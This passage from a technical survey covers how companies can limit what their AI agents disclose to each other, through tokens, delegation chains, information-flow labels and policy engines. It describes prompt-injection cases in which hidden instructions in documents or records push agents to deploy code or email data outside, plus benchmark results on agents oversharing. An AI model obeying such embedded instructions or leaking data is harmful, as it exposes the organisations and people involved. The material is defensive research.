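Ko and colleagues would measure the share of attack prompts that a system blocks. This misses the payroll leak because neither question is an attack prompt on its own. Labelling both questions as attack prompts would not fix the measure, because a firewall that blocked only the contractor's second question would fully protect the salary but score 50%. If a secret had ten essential pieces, blocking one would protect it but score 10%. Ko and colleagues suggest that operators might halt a system if a measure drops below 0.9, which would mean halting both of these successful defences. Their separate confidentiality measure, the share of messages that leak sensitive data, would be zero in the payroll case even though the salary leaks, because neither message leaks anything by itself.

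Their count of harmless prompts blocked by mistake is still useful, because a firewall that prevents leaks by refusing most questions is a poor one. But they did not measure the outcome. Patil and colleagues checked whether the attacker ended up with the secret, and paired each such case with a harmless one. A company could test its own agents this way with invented secrets.

*Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a more general measure for agents that work in a chain. It measures how much the final output reveals about all the agents' private data together, using mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Unlike Ko and colleagues' measures, it captures accumulation. But calculating it requires knowing what every agent is keeping private, and nobody knows that for both A's and B's agents.

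### Disclosure budgets and private comparison of logs

Several systems proposed in 2026 keep a running total of what they have disclosed. *PlanTwin* (2026) protects data that an agent describes to an outside model when asking for help with planning. Each field in a record has a weight that reflects how much it could help identify the record. The software adds up the weights of the fields disclosed so far and blocks any release that would take the total over a limit. The paper presents this as a practical rule without a formal guarantee, and the rule's usefulness depends on someone choosing sensible weights.

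*Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) has a stronger mathematical basis. It limits how far a private document can shift the wording of an answer from what the system would have written without it. The shift is measured in nats, a unit of information. A random six-digit code contains about 13.8 nats, and an answer limited to 4 nats gives the recipient at most a 34% chance of guessing it. The limits add up over several answers about the same document, so four such answers could reach 16 nats, and full disclosure would no longer be ruled out. The paper therefore recommends keeping a separate running total for each document.

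*Leaks by Installments* tested whether such a total works against split requests. In the simulated tutoring system, a record kept across sessions reduced the success rate of split requests from 33.8% to 24.6%, with no loss to honest students at the standard setting. It worked much better against students who submitted the same problem with different numbers, whose success rate fell from 100% to 10.6%. The system caught them by comparing the structure of its answers, because comparing the wording of the requests missed nearly all of them. A stricter limit reduced leaks further, but the share of weaker honest students who completed their work fell from 94.0% to 85.9%.

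In all three systems, one party keeps the total. If A and B each set their own limit, an outsider could use up both. A shared total would fix this, but the companies would have to report each disclosure to each other or to someone they both trust.

Cryptography might let the organisations compare records without revealing everything in them. *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) describes a method for detecting attackers who target several institutions at once. Each institution enters the internet addresses that have contacted its network, and the method reveals only those that appear in several institutions' records.

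A and B could in principle use this method to find out who has been questioning both their agents. They would have to label their questions by topic in the same way, because the method finds identical entries and the outsider's two questions are different. One is about a product's test results and the other is about the equipment at a plant. Even then, an outsider who used a different identity with each company would escape notice. The method also reports overlaps in past records, so it could show that a leak had probably happened but could not have prevented it.

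A simpler option is to divide the responsibility in advance. Under differential privacy, A and B could each take half of a total privacy budget for the same records. The composition rule would then hold without either company seeing the other's log, although one might run out while the other still had budget left. For facts that noise cannot protect, they could agree which company answers questions on a given topic. If B's agent referred every question about remote-access products to A, the outsider would have to ask A both questions, and A could keep them in a single record. However, B could no longer answer some harmless questions about its own published work, and A's old tender would still be available to anyone who already knew which product had done badly.

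## Can credentials carry the limits across the boundary?

A can write its first constraint, that B's agent may read only the plant 7 folder, into the credential the agent uses to reach A's files. Credentials do much less to enforce rules about what B does with the files afterwards.

### Access tokens

Many online services issue credentials through OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets one program use another service without learning the user's password. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a calendar service that reads a traveller's itinerary from an airline. The traveller approves the access, and an authorisation server issues an access token, which the calendar service presents with each request to the airline.

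An access token is often a short signed record with a few standard fields. For the audit, A's token for B's agent might contain:

- Issuer: A's authorisation server
- Subject: B's audit agent
- Audience (the service that should accept the token): A's file server
- Scope (what the token permits): read the plant 7 folder
- Expiry: 17:00 today

A's file server checks the signature and compares each request with the fields. It refuses a request for the plant 4 folder, whatever reason the agent gives.

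Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. The thieves in the Drift incident used stolen tokens of this kind. A narrow scope and an early expiry limit what a thief can do with a token. An issuer can also tie a token to a cryptographic key, so that anyone using the token must prove they have the key too.

### Impersonation and delegation

An agent often works on someone's behalf, and its token can identify either that person alone or both of them. Suppose Priya, an audit manager at B, asks B's audit agent to fetch a case file from B's archive. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, calls it impersonation if the agent's token identifies only Priya, so that the archive cannot distinguish the agent from her. In delegation, the token identifies both, so the archive can identify the agent as acting for Priya. Delegation lets B give Priya access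 to a file but deny it to her agent, and log which of them opened each file.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, also known as RFC 8693, is a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. It describes how a program swaps one token for another:

1. The audit agent sends B's authorisation server a "subject token", which represents Priya.
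2. It normally adds an "actor token", which represents the agent itself. It can also name the service it wants to reach and the scope it needs.
3. The server validates both tokens and applies B's policy. Priya's token may include a field called `may_act`, which names a party that may act for her, and the server can check the agent against it.
4. The server issues a new token, with Priya as the subject and the agent in a field called `act`.
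5. The agent presents the new token to the archive.

If the agent sends no actor token, the result can only be impersonation. Even when it sends one, the server may issue a token that doesn't identify the agent.

The `act` field can also record a chain of actors. If the audit agent passes the job to B's reporting agent, the reporting agent can exchange the token again. The new token names the reporting agent as the current actor, with the audit agent nested inside it as an earlier actor. However, a service that receives the token must base its decision only on the main fields and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as "informational only".

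The receiver therefore does not have to check whether each earlier agent had the right to pass on the work, and it is not allowed to refuse a request because of an earlier agent. Suppose A distrusts its supplier and wants its file server to reject any request that has passed through the supplier's agent. The nested fields might show that a request did so, but a server that follows the standard cannot reject it for that reason. A would have to refuse to give the supplier's agent a token.

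The standard also leaves other protections for each organisation to decide. Jones and colleagues suggest limiting a token's scope and lifetime to prevent abuse, but do not require the new token to be narrower than the old one. The exchange also creates no lasting link between the two tokens, so cancelling Priya's original token does not automatically cancel the agent's.

### How a holder narrows a token

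In token exchange, an authorisation server issues every new token. Some other tokens let the holder narrow their authority before passing them on, without contacting the issuer. This is called attenuation, and the best-known example of such a token is the macaroon, introduced in 2014.

A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of restrictions and a code that seals them. To make the code, A uses a secret key *K* and a keyed hash function *H*. This function turns a key and a text into a code of fixed length, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code to the key. A computes:

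*s*₀ = *H*(*K*, identifier)

*s*₁ = *H*(*s*₀, "only the plant 7 folder")

*s*₂ = *H*(*s*₁, "only before 17:00")

A gives B the identifier, the two restrictions and *s*₂, but keeps *K*, *s*₀ and *s*₁ to itself. Now suppose B hires a subcontractor, C, to examine the remote-access logs. B uses *s*₂ as the key to add a restriction of its own:

*s*₃ = *H*(*s*₂, "only the remote-access logs")

B gives C the identifier, the three restrictions and *s*₃. C could add a fourth restriction in the same way, but it cannot remove the third. A macaroon with only the first two restrictions needs the code *s*₂, which C never received and cannot calculate from *s*₃. When C sends a request, A's file server starts from *K*, repeats the calculation and compares the result with C's code. If C has deleted or changed a restriction, the codes differ and the server refuses the request. If the codes match, the server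 checks that the request satisfies every restriction.

Prakash (2026) points out in *AIP* that any server that can check a macaroon could also forge one, because checking requires the secret key. This matters little when A's own server checks A's tokens, but A would not want to give the key to B. Biscuit, a newer format, uses public-key signatures instead. A signs each token with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with A's public key but cannot use that key to create a token.

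### The audit token over two hops

A full token for the audit might also limit how often its holders can delegate. A would allow B to delegate once, and B would not allow C to delegate at all.

| Limit | A's limits for B | Limits B adds for C |
|---|---|---|
| Folder | Plant 7 | Remote-access logs within plant 7 |
| Expiry | 17:00 | 14:00 |
| Further delegations | 1 | 0 |

At 13:30, C asks A's file server for a remote-access log. The request satisfies all the limits, so the server sends the file. C then asks for a network plan in the plant 7 folder. This satisfies A's limits but not B's, so the server refuses. It would also refuse a request for a log at 15:00, because C's token would have expired by then, although B's would still work.

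The depth limit requires a token that records each delegation, as in Prakash's design. If C added a delegation to another firm, A's server would count one delegation more than the limit allows and refuse that firm's requests.

A's server can enforce B's limits on C even though A had no part in setting them. A doesn't need to know B's internal roles or keep an account for C. But it must decide in advance whether to accept subcontractors, because B can add one without asking. If A wants none, it can set the number of further delegations allowed to zero.

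But a depth limit applies to tokens, not data. B could download the logs and email them to C, who would then need no token. B's token also doesn't limit A's agent, which needs its own narrowed token for the audit.

Someone also has to choose the right limits at the start. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey from November, notes that this choice may depend on a model. If A's agent mistakenly requests a token that covers every plant, cryptography will prevent B from widening it further, but A's server will still accept requests for all the plants.

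### Getting a token from another organisation

In the two-hop example, A had already given B a token. But B's agent may arrive with only a token from B's authorisation server, which A's file server doesn't recognise. Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, describe how the agent can use it to get one from A:

1. B's agent finds the address of A's authorisation server.
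2. It asks B's authorisation server to exchange its current token for a grant addressed to A's server.
3. B's server returns the grant, a signed statement that identifies the person or agent making the request. In the draft's example it is valid for 60 seconds.
4. B's agent presents the grant to A's authorisation server.
5. A's server checks the signature with B's public key. If it accepts the grant, it issues an access token for A's systems.
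6. B's agent uses this token to open the plant 7 folder.

The two companies have to establish trust beforehand, usually by exchanging public keys. A's server must refuse a grant if it cannot identify the subject. It also should not issue a refresh token, which would let B's agent renew its access even after Priya had logged out at B.

Either authorisation server may add, remove or change information along the way, because the same person may have different usernames at the two companies, or a bank may want to tell a payment company a customer's transaction limit but not the type of account. Schwenkschuster and colleagues do not define a format for this information, saying only that both sides should agree on what it means and apply consistent access controls.

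This freedom does little harm for access to A's folder, because A's server writes the final token. The risk is greater when A's agent needs a token to call B's agent. A's server might put "no disclosure before A's security review" in its grant, but B's server writes the token that B's systems will read. B's server could leave out the condition, or keep it in a field that none of B's systems check. A model's summary can lose a constraint in a similar way, but here fixed software makes the change, so A and B can test it before the audit.

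### Standards for agents in late 2026

The IETF has approved the chaining specification (Schwenkschuster and colleagues), which in October 2026 was waiting for an editor before publication as a standard. According to the IETF's summary, the specification has many implementations, including one in Keycloak, an open-source login server.

In a separate draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) recommend ways to apply existing standards to agents rather than propose a new protocol. They treat an agent as an ordinary OAuth client whose token identifies both the agent and the user it works for. The agent should use identity chaining to reach another organisation's systems. A tool that receives a token should exchange it for one meant for the next service, because forwarding the original makes theft easier.

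The draft also covers changes during a task, such as A's security team withdrawing an approval on the third day of the audit. Systems can subscribe to notices that someone has revoked access or that a risk has increased. Kasselman and colleagues say that a system that receives such a notice must stop using outdated tokens and stored decisions without undue delay. This would help A only if B's systems subscribed to A's notices and acted on them.

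The draft does not specify how an agent turns a task in ordinary language into a list of permissions. When an agent seeks a person's approval, a click in a chat window is not enough, because the draft requires the authorisation server to record the approval as a grant, for example after sending a notification to the person's phone.

An A2A card can specify how a client logs in, and according to Prakash the protocol supports token exchange. However, he finds no mechanism in A2A that verifies A's authority to delegate a task, limits what B's agent may do, or records the delegation for a later audit. A and B have to decide for themselves who issues tokens, which scopes exist and what each scope means.

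| Work | What it covers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange (RFC 8693) | Swapping tokens and naming the current actor | Published standard |
| Identity chaining | Getting a token from another organisation's server | Approved and awaiting an editor in October |
| *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* | Using existing standards for agents | Adopted by an IETF working group; continues under a new name |
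| A2A 1.0 | Exchanging tasks between agents | Stable since March; leaves limits on delegation to implementers |

Other proposals are less advanced. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, notes that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent delegated actors across different kinds of token. That April draft is one person's proposal, not the work of an IETF group. Minutes from a June meeting (IETF, 2026) show that the OAuth working group was still sorting through overlapping proposals, several of which use the same acronym.

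Responsibility for the standards is also divided. In July, slides for a proposed IETF group on agent communication left authorisation to the OAuth group, agent identity to the WIMSE group, and A2A to the Linux Foundation. A and B can combine the results, but they may have to fill the gaps by contract.

### Signed delegation from a user

South and colleagues extend OAuth with a delegation token that the user signs. This token refers to two others, one identifying the user and one describing the agent. It can also include an expiry time, the limits on the agent's work and an address where a service can check whether the user has withdrawn permission. Any service that trusts the user's identity provider can check all three tokens.

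South and colleagues also ask which limits a service can enforce reliably. They distinguish task scoping, which restricts what an agent may do, from resource scoping, which restricts the files, tools and services it may use. A task such as "draft a financial report" is hard to describe as a fixed set of operations, whereas a server can easily block access to a folder. Rules in ordinary language can cover both, but readers may disagree about what counts as "sensitive data".

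South and colleagues therefore recommend resource limits as the foundation. A user might write that an agent may use one project's folders but not its financial records. A model translates this into formal rules, the user reviews them, and ordinary software enforces them. South and colleagues did not test how accurately models make this translation, and their design depends on users reading the rules before approving them.

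### A token that grows with each delegation

Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) records the whole chain of delegation in one token, using the Biscuit format for chains of more than one step. The first block sets the widest permitted scope, a spending limit, an expiry time and a maximum depth. Each agent that delegates adds a signed block, which can only narrow these limits and must give a reason for the delegation. After finishing the work, the last agent can add a block with the cost and a code that identifies the result. In A2A, the token would travel in the task's metadata.

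The checks take little time. A token with five delegations was under 2.5 kilobytes, and checking it took less than a millisecond. In ten runs with two agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash, the protocol added an average of 2.35 milliseconds to a job lasting about 2.7 seconds, or 0.086%. Prakash ran the tests on one computer, so the results leave out network delays between companies. He has not compared AIP with a full OAuth system.

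AIP also rejected all 600 attacks in a security test. There were six kinds of attack, each repeated 100 times:

- using a tool outside the delegated scope
- delegating more often than the token allowed
- presenting an expired token
- presenting a token signed with the wrong key
- leaving the reason for a delegation blank
- altering the token

Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of these but not the extra delegation or the blank reason, because they had no rules for either. The result shows that AIP's six checks work, but not that AIP would stop 600 different attacks, since each kind repeated much the same test.

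Prakash acknowledges that AIP does not prevent an agent from misusing permissions it has, or several agents from doing so together. The spending limit also applies to each token separately. If B has a token with a limit of $5, it could give two subcontractors tokens for $5 each, and neither token would show that the subcontractors could spend $10 between them. The surrounding software has to track the total.

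AIP also relies on the receiving server to check the token, so it adds no protection when a server accepts requests without credentials. Prakash cites a 2025 scan by the security company Knostic of about 2,000 servers that offer tools to agents, none of which required authentication.

### Delegations in a live database

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, keep delegations in a database that servers consult at each request, because the contents of a token stay fixed after someone issues it. They describe six types of delegation:

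- Full delegation gives an agent all the rights of the person it acts for.
- Scoped delegation covers only some actions or resources, such as the plant 7 folder.
- Conditional delegation applies only in certain circumstances, such as while the agent is inside the company's network.
- Depth-bounded delegation limits how many times agents can pass the authority on.
- Temporal delegation ends at a set time.
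- Group delegation requires several people's approval. For example, A might require both the plant manager and the security team to agree.

Their main model covers scope, conditions and time. They only outline how to add depth limits and group approval.

An agent can open a file only if a person with access to it has delegated authority to the agent, directly or through other agents. The agent must also be working in the part of the organisation that the file belongs to. Ibrahim and Li prove that their rules grant access only when both conditions hold. If Priya loses access to a file, her agent loses it at the next check, without waiting for a token to expire, unless another person with access has also delegated authority to the agent. A company that wants to stop an agent therefore has to remove every such delegation.

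In one of Ibrahim and Li's examples, a design document contains a hidden instruction to push a project's code to production. The agent reading the document may treat the instruction as legitimate, but it only has permission to read. Another agent can push code, but only with a separate delegation. Ibrahim and Li did not test this with real agents or attacks.

They did measure the delay. In their largest test, with 1,000 users and about 786,000 records of who could access what, the typical check took just under 7 milliseconds, about 30% longer than without agents and delegations. The average time more than doubled because some checks were much slower, but even the average was short compared with the seconds a language model often takes to answer.

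Ibrahim and Li assume that one central authority runs the system, but A and B have no such authority. A could still use the system for its own files and register B's agent in it. A would not see B's delegation to its subcontractor unless B reported it, whereas with an AIP token A would see the delegation as soon as the subcontractor made a request. However, A can change its own database at any time, while AIP's first version has no working way to cancel tokens and relies on them expiring within an hour.

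### Can a token enforce a purpose?

A server checks a token only when an agent asks for something, so an agent can break A's second constraint, to use the data only for this audit, even though every token works correctly.

A can write the purpose into the token. AIP requires a reason for every delegation, and South and colleagues suggest including a summary of the agent's goal. A could mark its token "supplier audit only" and reject any request that declares a different purpose. A's logs would show the purpose B's agent declared for opening each file. If B later used the records to sell something, it could hardly claim it never received the condition.

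But A's server can check only what B's agent declares, so AIP can reject a blank reason but can't detect a false one. B also has to interpret the purpose. It might decide that comparing A's supplier with its other clients' suppliers is part of the audit, while A might consider that a new use. And B's other systems may never receive the condition, because the token is attached to the request and not to the copied file. B's sales agent could find the records in a shared folder with nothing to show that A had restricted them.

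A similar problem affects South and colleagues' proposal to give an assistant separate credentials for work and private life. They argue that services could then stop the assistant from using work documents to fill in personal forms. The credentials could prevent it from opening a work file during a personal task. But if it had already read the file and still had the contents in memory, the website would receive only a valid personal credential and some text, with nothing to show where the text came from.

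A's fourth constraint has the same gap, because B's agent emails its draft using B's own mail server and credentials. A could require B to submit the draft through A's systems, and wait until the security review is done to issue a token for sending it to the supplier. This would stop B's agent from sending the draft early through A's systems, but not from attaching its own copy to an ordinary email.

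## Can rules travel with the data and be enforced on arrival?

A token limits what B's agent can request from A, but it has no effect on copies that B already holds. Information-flow control instead gives each piece of data a label that lists who may receive it, and software checks the label whenever the data moves.

### Labels with owners

Many early systems relied on one authority to rank all data, for example with "secret" above "public". *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* (Myers and Liskov, 1997) describes labels for parties that share data without fully trusting one another. A label contains one or more policies, each with an owner and a list of the readers that owner permits. Someone may receive the data only if every owner lists them as a reader.

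Suppose B's draft report combines A's plant 7 records with benchmark figures that B compiled from its audits of other clients:

| Data | Readers A permits | Readers B permits | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant 7 records | A, B | No policy | A, B |
| Benchmark figures | No policy | B | B |
| Draft report | A, B | B | B |

When a program combines two pieces of data, the result keeps the policies of both. Let *R*(*L*, *o*) be the readers that owner *o* permits in label *L*, or everyone if *o* has no policy there. If *L*₁ and *L*₂ are the labels of the two inputs, the combined label *L*₁ ⊔ *L*₂ satisfies, for every owner:

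*R*(*L*₁ ⊔ *L*₂, *o*) = *R*(*L*₁, *o*) ∩ *R*(*L*₂, *o*)

The symbol ∩ means that only readers on both lists remain. Combining data can therefore shorten the list of readers but never extend it.

Under these rules B cannot yet show its draft to A, because the benchmark figures are for B alone. B can add A to its own policy, perhaps after checking that the draft identifies no other client. Relaxing a policy in this way is known as declassification, and it requires the authority of the policy's owner. The supplier could read the draft only if A and B both added the supplier to their policies. A would do so once its security review had approved the draft, as A's fourth constraint requires. B's agent could not change A's policy, even if it had misunderstood A's rule.

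This scheme needs no central authority to set the rules, but it needs trustworthy software wherever the data goes. It controls who may read the data, but not what they use it for. A could list B's audit team as a reader and leave out B's sales team, but the auditors could still use the records for another purpose.

### Sticky policies and usage control

A sticky policy is a machine-readable rule that stays attached to data after its release. If the rule is only a tag on a file, the recipient can delete it. *Towards Accountable Management of Identity and Privacy* (Casassa Mont, Pearson and Bramhall, 2003) described a stronger version. The sender encrypts the data in a way that depends on the policy, and a separate authority supplies the key only when the recipient meets the policy's conditions. If the recipient alters the policy, decryption fails. Once the recipient has decrypted the data,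 however, they can make an unprotected copy.

Usage control continues the checks while someone is using the data. In *The UCON_ABC Usage Control Model*, Park and Sandhu (2004) let an access decision depend on the user's rights, on actions the user must perform and on circumstances such as the time. The system can withdraw access during use if any of these changes. A could require B's document reader to open the plant 7 records only inside the audit workspace, log every search and close the files when the audit ends.

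This comes closer to enforcing A's second constraint, to use the data only for this audit, because software can check which workspace a file is in even though it can't detect the purpose the file is used for. B would have to use a document reader that applies A's rules, and even then an auditor at B could retype a finding into a sales pitch.

### Keeping labels outside the language model

A language model may drop or misread a label in its text, so recent designs keep labels in the ordinary software around the model. The best known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). One model, the planner, reads only the user's request and writes the plan as a short program. A second, quarantined model, which has no tools, reads emails, files and other untrusted material. An interpreter runs the program and, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains,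 records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a policy.

Suppose B's agent runs on CaMeL and an auditor asks the agent to summarise the plant 7 records for the audit team. A hidden line in the records might distort the summary, but it could not add a step to the plan that sends an email, because the planner never reads the records. The summary would also inherit the records' restriction to readers at A and B.

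Researchers often test such designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in areas like email, banking and travel, with attacks hidden in the material the agent reads. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks with comparable task performance. But Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that such strict policies reduce task completion by up to 30%.

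FIDES, a Microsoft system, tries to reduce this loss. It hides a tool's result from the planner only if reading the result would restrict what the agent may do next (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*). The planner can also ask a quarantined model a question with a limited set of answers. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so a policy can allow the planner to act on it even when the source is untrusted.

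With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. With GPT-4o, it completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent under the same enforcement, and with the reasoning model o1, it completed 16% more. When Costa and colleagues turned off the policy checks, some attacks succeeded again, so the protection came from the checks, not from hiding the data.

FIDES tracks direct flows of data but not everything someone could infer from an agent's behaviour. If B's agent contacted the supplier's emergency desk only when it found a serious weakness, doing so would reveal that it had found one. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would block most useful work.

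A gap that matters more between companies is that FIDES labels list permitted readers but not the owners who set the lists. In the tests by Kolluri and colleagues, an agent could send data either if all recipients were permitted readers or if the decision to send came from a trusted context. A user's instruction counts as trusted. If an auditor at B told the agent to email the draft to the supplier, the software would allow it, even though A had not allowed it. This rule makes sense within one company, whose employees may have authority to release its data. But only A should be able to authorise the release of A's data, as in the model by Myers and Liskov. FIDES can require both conditions, but B would have to choose that setting.

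Kolluri and colleagues built a successor, Prudentia, that shows the planner the labels and policies so it can avoid steps that would need approval. With o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without any human approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent that had no labels and asked before every consequential action. Prudentia also lets a user approve a source once, so a user who receives an email containing ten jobs can endorse the email instead of approving each job. It has no equivalent shortcut for releasing confidential data, because whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation.

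### When labelled agents work together

Protecting each agent separately does not protect the whole system. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with three agents that each run CaMeL. A user asks the lead agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. A database agent fetches the records, one of which contains a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address. The lead and database agents' planners never read the records, so their plans stay the same. But the lead agent puts the summary into its request to a notification agent, which treats the whole request as coming from its user. The notification agent's planner reads the hidden instruction and adds the email to its plan.

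Peters-Gill and colleagues call it "boundary laundering" when untrusted data becomes trusted as it crosses from one agent to another. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. The receiving planner reads the instructions but gets only the names of the data items. An interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the data keeps its labels when it moves.

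They tested five models on 949 attack cases each, using a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0% with multi-CaMeL. However, the attacks were fixed in advance, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without either defence. The experiment shows that multi-CaMeL protects agents' plans from hijacking, but it set no rules on who could read the data, so it doesn't show that the labels keep data from the wrong recipient.

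On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent reduced task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points, or 0.85 for the strongest models. Most failures occurred because the planner had to commit to a plan before seeing the data. In several runs, a sub-agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for others, which the lead agent then used without detecting the mismatch.

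Other successors make labels last longer or cover more tools:

- *Flowsh* (2026) stores labels with the files themselves, so they survive from one agent session to the next.
- GAAP, which *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes, keeps a history of disclosures across tasks.
- *APPA* (2026) can work with tools that nobody has labelled yet, which would help a company whose partner has only begun to adopt labels.

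None of the designs in this table gives A control over B's systems:

| Design | Where it keeps labels | What A would have to trust at B |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL and multi-CaMeL | With the values in the planner's program | The interpreter and the planner's instructions |
| FIDES and Prudentia | On messages, tool results and stored values | The user, planner and tools |
| Flowsh | On files | The computer outside the agent's protected area |

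Multi-CaMeL could in principle carry A's labels to B, but whether they were applied would depend on B's interpreter. Its experimenters ran all the agents themselves, in a hierarchy with one lead agent, and left peer-to-peer agents to later work. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found eight academic designs for labelling trust in data, tools or agents, but no production system that used such labels.

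### A rule as a signed object

Labels mainly cover who may receive data. The signed records that Li and colleagues propose against constraint drift cover more. In their scheme, called Constraint State Governance, A's fourth constraint might become:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Rule text, stored as a hash | Send nothing outside A and B before A's security review |
| Test | Block other recipients unless A's approval is on record |
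| Scope | The supplier audit |
| Priority | Above any reporting deadline |
| Expiry | The end of the audit |
| Version | 3 |

The hash, a code computed from the text, would reveal any later change to the rule's wording. The software also maintains a signed record of all current rules, permissions, labels and withdrawals. When an agent proposes a critical action, such as sending a file or deleting one, the software works out the action's likely effects and checks them:

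1. Freshness: the proposal refers to the current record, not an old one.
2. Authority: the agent has a valid permission that nobody has withdrawn.
3. Scope: the effects stay within that permission.
4. Flow: the data's labels allow it to go to that destination.
5. Rules and evidence: the action passes every rule's test, and any required approval is on file.

If one check fails, the software blocks the action. It logs each decision with a hash that depends on the previous entries, so later tampering is detectable.

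The freshness check would stop B's agent from relying on an outdated handoff record after A's security team had withdrawn its approval.

Li and colleagues argue that no critical action can take place without passing every check, provided three assumptions hold. The first, a standard assumption in cryptography, is that nobody can forge a signature or find two records with the same hash. The second is that every critical action goes through the checking software. The third is that each rule's test judges the action's effects correctly. The second assumption is especially hard to meet between companies, because B's mail server would have to refuse every message that had not passed the check.

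### What AgentLeak measured

Li and colleagues tried part of their scheme on recordings from *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), a benchmark for privacy leaks in multi-agent systems. It has 1,000 scenarios set in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario contains 29 sensitive fields, but the task needs only three. Two experts in each area judged which fields were necessary. A scheduling agent, for example, needs a patient's name and preferred times but not the diagnosis.

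In the multi-agent runs, a coordinator shared the work with one other agent. The benchmark can monitor seven channels, including tool inputs and logs, but the main results cover the final output, messages between the agents and shared memory. Five models produced 4,979 usable recordings. El Yagoubi and colleagues counted a leak whenever an unnecessary sensitive field appeared in a channel. Final outputs leaked in 27.2% of recordings, messages in 68.8% and shared memory in 46.7%. In 41.7% of recordings, an internal channel leaked but the final output did not.

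Messages leaked about as often without an attack (69.3% of recordings) as with the strongest attacks (66.3%), which suggests that the agents routinely overshared. Leak rates for the models tested, all now old, ranged from 28.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 96.2% for Mistral Large. A language model detected most of the leaks, since 82% were paraphrases rather than exact copies. In a separate test, it missed 7.4% of true leaks and wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless passages.

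Most of these leaks were between agents in the same system, so they were not breaches in the usual sense. El Yagoubi and colleagues were testing whether agents share only what a task requires. If A's agent overshared in the same way with B's agent, A would be disclosing information to another company.

Li and colleagues replayed all 4,979 recordings under three conditions:

| Where the software removed forbidden data | Final output leaked | Messages leaked | Memory leaked | Any of the three leaked |
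|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 27.2% | 68.8% | 46.7% | 68.9% |
| Final output only | 2.9% | 68.8% | 46.7% | 68.8% |
| All three channels | 2.9% | 3.3% | 2.7% | 5.7% |

Filtering only the final output barely changed total exposure, because nearly every recording with a leak had one in a message. This supports checking data at each transfer, but it is much weaker evidence for Constraint State Governance as a whole. Li and colleagues edited recordings of finished runs, so the agents never had to continue without the removed data. The replay also tested only the labels and the log, not delegation.

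It also showed that a strict filter can easily remove too much. On a held-out set of recordings, the strictest policy eliminated forbidden exposure but also removed every permitted field from the final output. A more selective policy kept all the permitted fields, with 1.7% forbidden exposure.

A smaller live experiment by El Yagoubi and colleagues gives a better idea of how restricting data affects agents' work. They masked unnecessary fields in messages and memory while agents worked through 120 scenarios. Internal leakage fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, but task success also fell, from 78.6% to 73.9%. The benchmark supplied a list of necessary fields for each task, whereas A and B would have to write their own, and any mistake in it would either leak data or hold up the audit.

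### Judging a whole sequence of actions

Some rules depend on what an agent has already done. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of a bank that separates its advisers from its traders. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then asks a trading agent for help. Each step is allowed on its own, but together they can breach the separation.

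Kaptein and colleagues propose a policy engine that checks each action before it happens. Every policy considers the agent's identity, its past steps, the proposed step and a record shared by all the organisation's agents, and gives a score *p* between 0 and 1 for the probability of a violation. The engine combines the scores:

*v* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

Two policies with scores of 0.3 and 0.2 give *v* = 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44. Depending on the result, the engine lets the action proceed, pauses it (for example, to ask a person) or blocks it. Ten policies that each give 0.1 produce a combined score of 0.65, which might block an action that none of them would block alone.

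B could use a policy of this kind to stop its agent from sending any external email after it opens a plant 7 file, unless A's approval is on record. This would work even if the agent had paraphrased the file and the software had lost track of its label. But it would also block emails that had nothing to do with plant 7, whereas a label restricts only material derived from A's data. Costa and colleagues note that a planner could check both labels and past actions.

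*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* reports no experiments. It describes an implementation by Kyvvu, a company where Kaptein and Khan work. The implementation's scores are still severity ratings rather than tested probabilities. An organisation that does not control another company's agent can at best examine the agent's logs afterwards, which may reveal a violation but cannot prevent one. A could do this for B's agent only if B shared the logs. Kaptein and colleagues leave arrangements between organisations as an open problem.

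### Objections to labels and formal rules

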